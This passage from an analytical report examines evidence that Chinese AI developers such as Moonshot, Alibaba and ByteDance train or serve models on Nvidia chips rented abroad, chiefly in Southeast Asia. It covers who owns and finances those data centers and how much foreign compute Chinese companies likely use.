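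He did not name the Thai provider either. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence of distillation, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the two models' release dates left Moonshot enough time. A White House official may well have intelligence that he cannot publish, but outsiders cannot verify the Thai claim.

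Kratsios said that Moonshot had broken US export rules. Because of the headquarters test, that fits the servers Moonshot supposedly acquired, but it fits the chips in Thailand less well. If a non-Chinese company owned those chips and Moonshot only rented time on them, the rental was generally legal in July 2026. According to The Next Web, Kratsios had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, the parent of BIS, which may be why the post doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

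The replies were not very informative. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Standard published as *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the comments "entirely unfounded", but then talked about intellectual property. The next day Lin Jian of the foreign ministry credited Chinese AI to the country's technological self-reliance and to openness, and objected to politicizing technology and trade. He did not mention Thailand or Nvidia in the remarks Caijing quoted.

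#### Where were the Blackwell chips?

Three people with knowledge of the matter have since told The Information that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell ones. Their account supports what Kratsios said about the hardware but doesn't establish where the chips were.

The Nvidia Blackwell chips that Moonshot reportedly used to train Kimi K3 could have been in Thailand, in China if Moonshot or a supplier got servers into the country, or in both. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) says in its headline that Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. If that is right, at least some of the machines were in China, because a company that rents chips in Thailand imports nothing.

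The Next Web concluded too quickly that Kimi K3 proved Chinese companies could still use Blackwell chips by completely legal means. That conclusion would hold only if Moonshot trained the model on chips rented abroad, and not on servers it had acquired unlawfully.

A later story strengthens the evidence that Moonshot uses hardware in China, though not that it did so for K3. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relayed a Bloomberg report on financing documents for 32 servers in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. Their owner, Lingmeixin, is a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor. It bought the servers from a company that mainly sells liquor, using a 200 million yuan ($30 million) loan from a Beijing bank. It pledged the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security. How the liquor company got the servers is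 unknown.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, said they do not do business with the companies involved. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US license.

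Even if the documents are accurate, this cluster did not train Kimi K3, because the parties signed in August, after the model's release. The cluster is also small. At 40% utilization, its 256 B300s would perform roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days, about a quarter of the estimate for the 300 Malaysian servers in the hard-drive case.

The contract was worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly four and a half times the going rate in the United States. Prices like that in China give developers a strong reason to rent abroad, despite any drawbacks.

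#### Europe and Indonesia

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* relayed a CNBC report from early November 2026 that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data center about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more chips. The company mainly wanted them for inference but also asked about training capacity. The talks are evidence that Moonshot wanted overseas capacity, but they don't show that it had any.

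The lease's 8,000 chips are more than three times the estimated size of the cluster in the hard-drive case. Without knowing the order of priorities, a reporter who learned of a lease this large would naturally have assumed that Moonshot was going to train on it.

Later that month, Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, in the week that the US government announced the November 2026 rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $3.35 per chip-hour, the rough price calculated earlier for Alibaba's deal with Megaspeed, that sum would rent about 5,100 chips for a year.

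The Indonesian deal may have been meant for training. Over the summer, two people had told The Information that Moonshot was planning Kimi K4, a significantly larger model than K3, and wanted more Blackwell chips for future models such as K4. But nobody has publicly tied the deal to K4.

It is somewhat more likely than not that Moonshot did part of its training in Thailand. Kratsios specifically named Thailand, three other people described the same generation of chips, and within months the company was negotiating for the same kind of chips in two other places. The main reason for doubt is that Moonshot may have had enough Blackwell servers inside China for its training. BIS has confirmed to The Information that it is formally investigating whether companies such as Moonshot are getting access to advanced American chips. The results could settle the question if BIS publishes them.

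### Smaller developers

The most convincing account of a training job is Huang and Lin's report of the four engineers who carried hard drives abroad, although nobody has identified their employer. A company that only wanted to serve foreign users would not have needed to take 80 terabytes of data out of China or bring model parameters back. But the account depends on one newspaper, and because the developer is anonymous, no one can check whether the resulting model was good.

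Indosat bought 32 racks, or 2,304 Blackwell chips, for the Shanghai startup INF Tech. The developer, hardware and price are known, but INF Tech's agreement to use the cluster, while good evidence of access, is only indirect evidence of training. Training is the likelier use, because a startup without a large foreign audience would have less need for that many chips abroad for inference.

The evidence that Tencent has trained abroad is weaker for now. It has a planned lease in Indonesia, and Zuhair includes it among the Chinese companies that have invested in offshore cloud partners, mostly in Singapore. Neither fact is strong evidence of what Tencent would run there.

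Chinese developers have probably trained abroad more often than the press has found. One person in the industry told Caijing that he had spent the past year or two helping Chinese companies inspect AI data centers in Southeast Asia. He has a commercial interest in making the business look popular, but people who sell to these companies are among the few who would know how common the practice is.

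### DeepSeek, the exception

The Financial Times report that placed Alibaba's and ByteDance's training in Southeast Asia described DeepSeek as an exception. People with knowledge of the matter said DeepSeek was training its models inside China, on a sizable cluster of Nvidia chips built up before the US export bans took effect. DeepSeek was also working closely with Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, which had sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou to help adapt the next generation of Chinese chips to AI training. DeepSeek and Huawei did not reply.

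In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official gave a different account, saying that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced AI chip, possibly in violation of US export controls, according to the Reuters story in The Standard. Nvidia's most advanced chip was by then Blackwell, which did not exist when the first bans took effect, so DeepSeek could not have stockpiled it beforehand.

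This does not necessarily contradict the Financial Times about location. The official described a possible violation, and renting chips in a third country was generally legal, so the description better fits controlled hardware that somebody delivered to DeepSeek, most likely in China. However, Kratsios's post shows that officials do not always distinguish possessing chips from renting them. The two accounts may also concern different models. DeepSeek probably trained in China, but perhaps not on chips it had acquired lawfully.

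DeepSeek's example shows that a strong Chinese developer could manage without offshore computing, at least for a time. It is weak evidence that other developers could do the same, because startups that entered the field later could not buy the same chips before the bans.

### What job postings can and cannot reveal

Wu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried a less direct method. In June 2026 they read 1,604 job postings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, reasoning that a company has to reveal something about its plans in order to hire the right people.

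They concluded that Chinese startups rent computing power from domestic cloud companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and increasingly build their own data centers. Moonshot was hiring one person to buy cloud capacity and another to coordinate public clouds with its own computing centers. MiniMax was looking for people to help build company data centers. DeepSeek advertised a data center job in Inner Mongolia, which is consistent with reports that it trains in China.

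This is weak evidence against offshore training, as Wu and colleagues more or less acknowledge in a footnote, where they say they saw nothing in the postings about foreign cloud capacity. They would probably have seen nothing even if the practice were common, because companies advertise for skills, and an engineer needs the same skills to run a training job in Johor as in Beijing. A developer that signs its foreign leases through a shell company in Singapore is also unlikely to mention them on its careers page.

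The chips a Chinese cloud company uses are not necessarily in China. Alibaba and ByteDance both rent capacity in Southeast Asia, so a startup that rents from either of them could in principle end up using chips in Malaysia, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

Another finding from the same study arguably points the other way. The researchers' best guess is that Chinese developers often use Chinese-made chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from its main body of text. Z.ai trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips, but the model has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the company's largest models. If the guess is right, most large pretraining runs by Chinese companies still need Nvidia chips, whether from old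 stock, licensed sales, smuggling or rental abroad.

The study also helps in judging future reports of Chinese developers renting foreign clusters. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai. If MiniMax is found to be renting a foreign cluster, the first explanation to consider is that it is serving customers. For Z.ai, training would be more likely.

### How the cases compare

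In the table below, "strong" means documents or a detailed first-hand account support the claim. "Moderate" means the claim rests on several unnamed people, or on a named official's statement with some other support. "Weak" means the claim is inferred from other facts.

| Developer | Access to controlled chips abroad | Training abroad | Serving users from abroad | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Strong: corporate and contract records for Malaysia | Moderate: two unnamed people | Moderate: press reports, and it sells cloud services abroad | None to the Financial Times; declined to comment or did not respond on Megaspeed |
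| ByteDance | Strong: loan documents for Norway, press reports for Malaysia and the United States | Moderate: the same two people | Moderate: press reports, and it has a large foreign business | None to the Financial Times |
| Moonshot | Moderate: a named official on Thailand, then reported deals and talks elsewhere | Weak to moderate: good evidence of Blackwell chips, but only one official's "likely" for training in Thailand | Weak: talks in Europe, no known contract | No immediate reply on Thailand; disputes the documents on servers in China |
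| Unnamed developer with the hard drives | Strong: detailed account of about 300 rented servers in Malaysia | Strong: data went out and model parameters came back | No evidence | Not identified |
| INF Tech | Strong: a traced purchase of 32 racks for its use in Indonesia | Weak: the likeliest use of the racks | No evidence | Not covered here |
| Tencent | Moderate: a planned lease in Indonesia | No evidence | No evidence | Not covered here |
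| DeepSeek | No evidence | Moderate evidence against: unnamed people say that it trains in China | No evidence | None to the Financial Times |

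## Where are the data centers, and who owns and finances them?

Most of the foreign data centers that Chinese AI companies are known to use are in Southeast Asia, especially Malaysia. The companies rarely own the buildings. Their landlords include a Malaysian conglomerate, an operator backed by American private equity, and another in which a Chinese company holds a quarter stake. Banks in the region have lent much of the money.

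The industry measures data centers by the power available for computers, in megawatts. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so one megawatt can run about seven racks, or 500 chips. It could instead run perhaps 700 H100s, which each draw less power.

### Malaysia and its neighbors

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, has grown fastest. Its contracted data center capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research figures in the August 2026 Caijing article that Wallstreetcn republished. Contracted capacity is what customers have signed up for, and some of it is unbuilt. Introl, which sells data center services, says in its post *Singapore and Southeast Asia emerge as global AI infrastructure hubs* that Johor is developing 4.5 times the capacity it already operates.

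These totals don't break out how much of the capacity holds AI chips or serves Chinese customers. Satariano and Wu (2026) reported in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* that American companies are also investing billions of dollars in Malaysian data centers.

One of the largest Chinese projects with a published size is ByteDance's deal with the neocloud Aolani. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes about 500 systems containing 36,000 chips. At 72 chips each, the systems are probably full racks, and together they would need around 70 megawatts, only about 3% of Johor's contracted capacity. Aolani said at the time that it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, or 4% of the planned $2.5 billion.

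Many of the companies that sign the contracts are based in Singapore, but the country has little room for data centers. The government plans to release 300 megawatts of new capacity, and the first 80 should become available between 2026 and 2028, according to Introl. Contracted capacity in Johor is more than seven times the 300 megawatts planned in Singapore.

Nvidia's sales figures make Singapore look much more important than it is. Asia Times put Singapore's share at about a fifth of the company's $215.9 billion revenue in the year to January 2026. That share is based on billing addresses, and Nvidia has said that billing to Singapore does not mean delivery there. Caijing wrote that more than 99% of the equipment left Singapore and that big cloud companies distributed it to data centers across Southeast Asia. The claim about Southeast Asia is probably a misreading. In August 2025 Nvidia's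 finance chief, Colette Kress, said that US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the data center computing revenue billed to Singapore. Those customers could have installed the chips anywhere.

Indonesia has data centers larger than the known Chinese rentals there require. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the operator BDx has six data centers in the country, including a 500-megawatt campus in West Java. The 2,304 chips that Indosat bought for INF Tech would need about 4.5 megawatts, and the roughly 6,000 chips in Tencent's planned lease would need about 12 megawatts.

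In March 2025, Thailand approved three data center projects worth $2.7 billion, including a 300-megawatt facility, according to China Innovation Watch's *AI Boom Sparks $30B+ Data Center Gold Rush Across Southeast Asia* (2025). On September 4, 2026, Thai authorities suspended construction of 49 data centers while regulators wrote new rules on resource use and safety, Fortune (2026) reported that month.

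ByteDance also uses smaller sites in Europe, renting chips from Nscale in Norway and Iceland and operating data centers in Finland. Garcia Herrero (2026) reports in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that authorities or companies are also reviewing deals in Japan. She cites estimates that Southeast Asia accounts for two-thirds of China's demand for computing power rented abroad.

### Why Southeast Asia?

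Johor had plenty of land and cheaper electricity than neighboring Singapore, where many Chinese companies already had offices. Governments across Asia also offered tax breaks, discounted land and easy access to power and water. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, attributes the region's success in attracting investment in computing power to its location, digital economy and improving industrial policies.

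Distance to China matters less for training than for serving users, but Southeast Asia is well placed for both. It has good fiber connections and lies between the large digital markets of North and South Asia. Its sites are also near enough to China for staff to fly in when something goes wrong.

Some of the demand might once have gone to Hong Kong. Doug Adams, who runs NTT Global Data Centers, told Asia Times that most customers in the area now prefer Singapore and its neighbors. He suggested that undersea cables were partly why. After Washington raised security concerns, several American companies scaled back plans for direct links to Hong Kong, and projects such as the Pacific Light Cable Network rerouted toward Taiwan, the Philippines and Singapore. Export rules restricted sending controlled chips to Hong Kong in any case.

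These advantages explain why someone would build a data center in Malaysia, but US licensing rules probably also help explain why Chinese developers went there for Nvidia chips. Until November 2026, a non-Chinese company in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand could generally import the chips without a US license. Vietnam borders China and has cheap land, but BIS has required licenses for advanced chips there since 2023, and none of the well-documented rentals is in Vietnam. Its power shortages probably discouraged investors too.

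Southeast Asia's professed neutrality also helped because it meant the region could offer American computing technology to Chinese customers, according to Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026). Neutrality became harder to maintain when the November 2026 rule required licenses for chips going to all four countries and Brazil. Nvidia then told local partners that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

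### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have land, energy and plenty of capital. But as in Vietnam, importing advanced American chips has required a license since 2023, so the US government has been able to set conditions on large projects.

Alibaba's cloud business operates data centers in Dubai and serves Saudi customers through a joint venture, but this is not evidence that Alibaba trains models in the Gulf on controlled chips. Under the headquarters test, an exporter would need a license to ship such chips to Alibaba in the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. The detailed reports of Chinese companies renting controlled chips come from Southeast Asia, Europe and the United States.

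The Wall Street Journal's report on Chinese developers seeking Nvidia's Rubin systems mentioned the Middle East, but it described negotiations rather than operating clusters. American officials have worried about chips being sent on from the Gulf to China and about the Chinese connections of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Chinese hardware around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

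The American chip deals address these concerns. In May 2025 the US government announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts and said that American companies would operate the data centers. The Emirates promised to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements that BIS would oversee. The announcement did not specify whether a Chinese company could rent time on the chips. Even if the licenses allowed it, G42 or Humain would take a considerable risk by accepting an openly Chinese tenant, because each needs Washington's approval for its next shipment.

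ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia was about as large, at 36,000 B200s, and its owner could import the chips without negotiating such terms.

### Who owns the buildings?

Southeast Asian data centers are easier for foreign tenants to enter than American ones because most are built to be rented out. Garcia Herrero found that 84% of data centers in ASEAN countries were colocation sites, where customers bring their own servers, and that companies built the other 16% for themselves. In the United States, companies had built 48% of working capacity for themselves as of June 2026.

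The two largest operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the combined capacity of the region's ten largest. Both are connected to China mainly through ByteDance. GDS, a Chinese company, created DayOne in Singapore in 2022 as its international arm and still owns part of it. DayOne has sites in Singapore, Johor, Batam in Indonesia, Greater Bangkok, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Finland. Bridge has American backing. Bain Capital, a Boston firm, helped establish it in 2017, and Bridge opened a Malaysian facility for ByteDance in 2022.

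Bridge can be classed as an American investment because of its backers, or as a Chinese-linked operator because of its tenants. US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and are considering selling all four.

| Building operator or neocloud | Ownership or backing | Reported size of one relevant deal | Chinese user |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTL | Malaysian conglomerate | 96 megawatts for Megaspeed | Alibaba, through Megaspeed |
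| Bridge | Bain Capital | 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, since reassigned | ByteDance is a separate tenant |
| DayOne | GDS holds 25% | 18 megawatts for Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary | ByteDance is a separate tenant |
| Aolani, a neocloud that rents its buildings | Not established here | 36,000 B200 chips planned | ByteDance |

Two estimates put the Chinese share of the whole market at about a third. The New York Times studied 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand and found that at least 29, or 34%, were developed by companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers. The newspaper used investment filings, trade records and industry research data, according to *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). Garcia Herrero estimated that 32% of working capacity in the same four countries was linked to China. The share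 was above 45% in both Malaysia and Thailand.

The agreement between the two figures is reassuring, but the newspaper counted buildings regardless of size, while Garcia Herrero measured capacity. Both may also have relied on some of the same industry data. Neither figure measures how much AI training takes place or how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies use. A building may have only one Chinese tenant among many, and that tenant may be using it for something other than AI, such as running an online shop.

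The main uncertainty is that operators seldom name their tenants. Garcia Herrero's 32% includes only known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. The true share is almost certainly lower than that, given how much American companies are investing in the region, but it could easily be above 32%.

### Who pays for them?

By the end of September 2026, American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies that have relationships with China and build, supply or operate data centers in Southeast Asia, according to the New York Times analysis. The investors include Wall Street banks, hedge funds and managers of state pension money. Madata (2026), a Greek news site that summarized the analysis, reports that more than 300 financial firms had stakes and that nearly half of the projects with Chinese links had received some form of American funding.

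The $7.5 billion covers American investments in whole companies, which may have other customers and do business in other countries, so it doesn't measure how much Americans spent on computing power for China. It also leaves out many private deals that investors don't have to disclose, so total American investment in the sector may be considerably larger. The investments were generally legal.

Bridge, which leases data center space to ByteDance, is the clearest example of American money backing a Chinese developer's data center provider. In 2025 it secured about $2.8 billion in financing from international banks, including JPMorgan and Citigroup. Its backers also include the California Public Employees' Retirement System and other US state pension funds.

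Most of the financing comes from elsewhere, however. Since 2023, data centers in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which several banks make together. Garcia Herrero found that Southeast Asian banks supplied 31% of this money, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the region's data center industry has attracted about $50 billion from abroad, according to Madata. The two totals overlap, though it is hard to tell by how much, so adding them would count some money twice.

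Chinese banks' 12% share may understate their role, because they can also lend to tenants such as ByteDance. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to the company that was reportedly meant for data centers in Southeast Asia. That implies a total loan of about $29.5 billion, more than half as much as all syndicated lending to the region's data centers since 2023.

### Megaspeed

Tenants can also finance a neocloud by promising to use it. Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the Alibaba contracts, grew this way from almost nothing into Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

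Megaspeed registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023, according to business filings that Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed.

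Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation as a neocloud, according to a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today (2026). Nvidia's sales team had already introduced Alice Huang, who later ran Megaspeed, to Alibaba in 2022, according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites The Information. US officials suspect Huang of spying for China, an accusation Beijing denies.

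Two people told the New York Times that Megaspeed raised money and bought chips based on Alibaba's commitment to become a customer, and that Alibaba's customers could use the chips too. Five people said that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor.

Megaspeed's accounts fit this description. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. Yet its cash flow statement shows only about $845,000 going into investing activities in 2024. A company that bought billions of dollars of hardware with its own cash would normally report far more. Customer deposits and unpaid supplier bills could account for the difference, and Reuters found very large Alibaba deposits in the contract records. But the filings may also divide the business between Megaspeed and its subsidiaries in a way that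 hides where the money went.

#### How many chips did it buy?

By October 2025 the New York Times had traced nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Bloomberg later used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to find that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth, or about 136,000 chips, between its 2023 launch and November 2025, according to a summary by Thairath Online. More than half were Blackwell chips. The total is believable because it averages about $34,000 per chip, roughly what one would expect for a mix of generations.

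SemiAnalysis researchers Nanos, Nishball and Patel wrote in *MegaSpeed* that they had followed the neocloud Megaspeed's massive expansion in Malaysia but could not get access to its services to test them. They identified Alibaba as its primary customer, and a neocloud that builds for one large customer has little reason to sell to the public.

#### Did the chips reach China?

Two people told the New York Times that chips meant for data centers like these were sometimes smuggled into China. Crypto News Navigator, relaying the same customs figures, adds some circumstantial support by reporting a gap between the chips Megaspeed imported and the hardware it had deployed. The leases with YTL, Bridge and DayOne came to about 182 megawatts, enough for roughly 90,000 to 130,000 chips, depending on the generation. That is a little below the number imported, but the difference is weak evidence of smuggling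 because Megaspeed also had sites in Indonesia and some chips could have been waiting for a finished building.

Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center with links to Huang. This is evidence that restricted chips reached China, but it does not establish that Megaspeed supplied them. The contract records Reuters reviewed do not show the company's hardware going there.

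Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that no verifiable evidence supports the accusations. It has hired outside lawyers to examine the reports, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia initially said it had found no evidence of diversion and described Megaspeed as a company with no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia now says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but the New York Times found the company listed in Nvidia's partner network as late as November 2026. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia stopped supplying chips but did not update its list.

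Public evidence suggests but does not prove that Megaspeed was a smuggler. The evidence that it gave Alibaba remote access to Nvidia chips is much stronger, but US rules generally allowed such access at the time. The New York Times also reported that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military, though it was unclear whether any of the chips were used for the laboratory's work. Alibaba denies doing military work.

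Megaspeed was losing data center space before the US government blacklisted it. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge ended Megaspeed's contract at a Malaysian site after a US investigation began, and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider.

### What do the host governments allow?

Malaysia does not object to Chinese companies renting chips. But its trade ministry responded to the hard-drive case in June 2025 by offering to help other governments monitor trade in goods covered by their export controls, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

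Less than a month later, on July 14, 2025, the ministry began requiring anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, to get a permit and give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. The rule gives Malaysia its own legal basis for stopping a shipment to China, but it does not cover remote access, which involves no shipment. Malaysian officials are now checking whether Speedmatrix sent imported chips elsewhere.

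Singapore says it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but it does prosecute fraud and other breaches of its own laws. A false statement to a supplier can therefore be a crime there, even if the supplier asked because of an American export rule. In March 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases that reportedly involved Nvidia chips going to China. The government said that servers from the United States had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and that it did not know their final destination.

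Singapore police said in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of domestic law, after a US senator had asked the Commerce Department to look into the company. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had checked Megaspeed's shipments in Singapore on June 24 of that year. The investigation into Megaspeed and six people continues. Singapore has also charged four people and four companies over server deals, although Reuters described a chip fraud case against four people as unrelated to Megaspeed.

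Two Singaporean ministries responded cautiously to the November 2026 rule and did not promise to enforce it. They said they were studying it, consulting companies and American officials, and looking for ways to keep trusted access to the technology for local businesses, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

Thailand's recent intervention concerned electricity, water and safety more than chips, but it could still limit the data center space available to Chinese tenants. Thailand has also faced American pressure over smuggling. In May 2026, US authorities publicly accused a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI program of helping divert Nvidia servers worth billions of dollars to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*.

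China is also putting pressure on Southeast Asian governments. Its foreign ministry said in 2025 that it opposed coercing countries into restricting cooperation with China, and that it wanted to work with Malaysia and its neighbors to keep trade open. Southeast Asian governments have mostly tried to accommodate both the United States and China by acting against fraud and some physical shipments of chips, but not against chip rentals.

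## How much foreign computing power do Chinese companies use?

Chinese companies were probably renting about a million H100-equivalents of foreign computing power in 2026, before the November rule. That would be about 5% of the computing power in all the leading AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, and between a fifth and slightly more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies. The true figure could easily be half or twice as large, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

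Published estimates range from 670,000 to 9 million, mostly because they measure different things. Some count only rentals that journalists have found, while others count every chip that anyone could rent. Only some totals for "China's compute" include rentals.

### Between 670,000 and 9 million

The widest range comes from King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published on May 22.

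King's upper bound starts with the total for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips by the end of 2025, roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Removing the chips sold to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. King then subtracts the data centers that serve the leading American AI laboratories, which leaves about 11 million. A final adjustment for Nvidia's smaller customers, which the sales data group as "Other", lowers the total to about 9 million.

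These 9 million chips make up the entire rental market, including those rented by banks, drug companies, universities and startups around the world. Chinese companies could have been using all of them only if nobody else was renting.

A rough price check also suggests that the true figure is far lower. The Alibaba and Megaspeed contracts imply a price of about $3.35 an hour for a GB300. A GB300 counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the price per H100-equivalent is about $1.34 an hour. Renting 9 million H100-equivalents for a year at that price would cost about $106 billion, nearly half of Nvidia's total revenue in the year to January 2026. Renting a million would cost about $12 billion, a large but believable sum for a group of customers that includes Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

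The upper bound is also getting out of date. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated US production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, according to testimony published by the Hudson Institute. That is about 17 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as in the previous four years combined.

King's lower bound of 670,000 comes from rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the actual number is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate. Even 670,000 would add more than 60% to China's own computing power.

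The deals described so far in this report account for a good part of that. Tencent has one of the largest deals outside Southeast Asia. In December 2025, it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank. That deal, ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, Nscale's in Norway, the two Indonesian deals for INF Tech and Tencent, and all of Megaspeed's known imports add up to roughly 390,000 H100-equivalents.

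Chinese customers may never have used some of those chips. Aolani was operating only about 4% of the planned hardware when its deal with ByteDance became public, and Reuters could not establish which of Megaspeed's contracts went through. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, much of it in data centers that have not been built yet. A total based on signed contracts can therefore be higher than the number of chips in use, even though the press never reports many other rentals. King's 670,000 is a sensible low estimate, but the true figure could be lower.

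### Counting chips by source

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published two estimates of the total computing power available to Chinese companies. The first, Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up chips from every source and reached a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Rentals are inside that total, and they are its largest part:

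| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |

The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. For Chinese-made chips, the main uncertainty is how they compare with an H100. Huawei's chips make up more than three-quarters of that category, and their real performance may fall short of the published specifications.

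Zakaria estimated rentals with a Monte Carlo simulation. This method sets a range for each uncertain quantity, draws a random value from each range, adds the values up, and repeats the draws many thousands of times. He set ranges for clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, and for others in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. For some sites, such as INF Tech's, he had an actual chip count. A cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance had the largest effect on the result.

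He then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. This multiplier is the weakest part of the estimate because reporting can help estimate the size of a known cluster but can't show how many clusters reporters have missed. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for capacity, but he didn't know how many neoclouds agreed.

Evidence about electricity suggests his central estimate is possible. A million H100-equivalents would need about 800 megawatts if they were all GB300s and about 1,400 if they were all H100s. If two-thirds of that computing power is in Southeast Asia, as the estimates Garcia Herrero cited suggest, Chinese renters would need roughly 530 to 950 megawatts there. That is well below the contracted capacity of Johor alone, but not all of Johor's capacity is built and much of it serves other customers, so a million in early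 2026 may have been a little high.

Network delay probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large training runs, as one of ChinaTalk's readers pointed out. Zakaria had written that it probably does.

### Counting the work instead

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do, then how many chips that work would need.

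He started with inference, which includes chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance. He estimated that these uses would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve users sit idle some of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for sudden peaks. Assuming the chips are busy 55% of the time, he calculated that 431,000 H100-equivalents would need to be installed.

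For training, he started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the figure by half because he suspected that Chinese laboratories understate their use. He then estimated the number of large training runs at each type of company and reached a total of 298 million chip-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip supplies about 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 chips.

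Together that makes roughly 558,000. Corvino regarded this as a minimum and divided it by 20%, his estimate of how much of the whole Chinese fleet is in use at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

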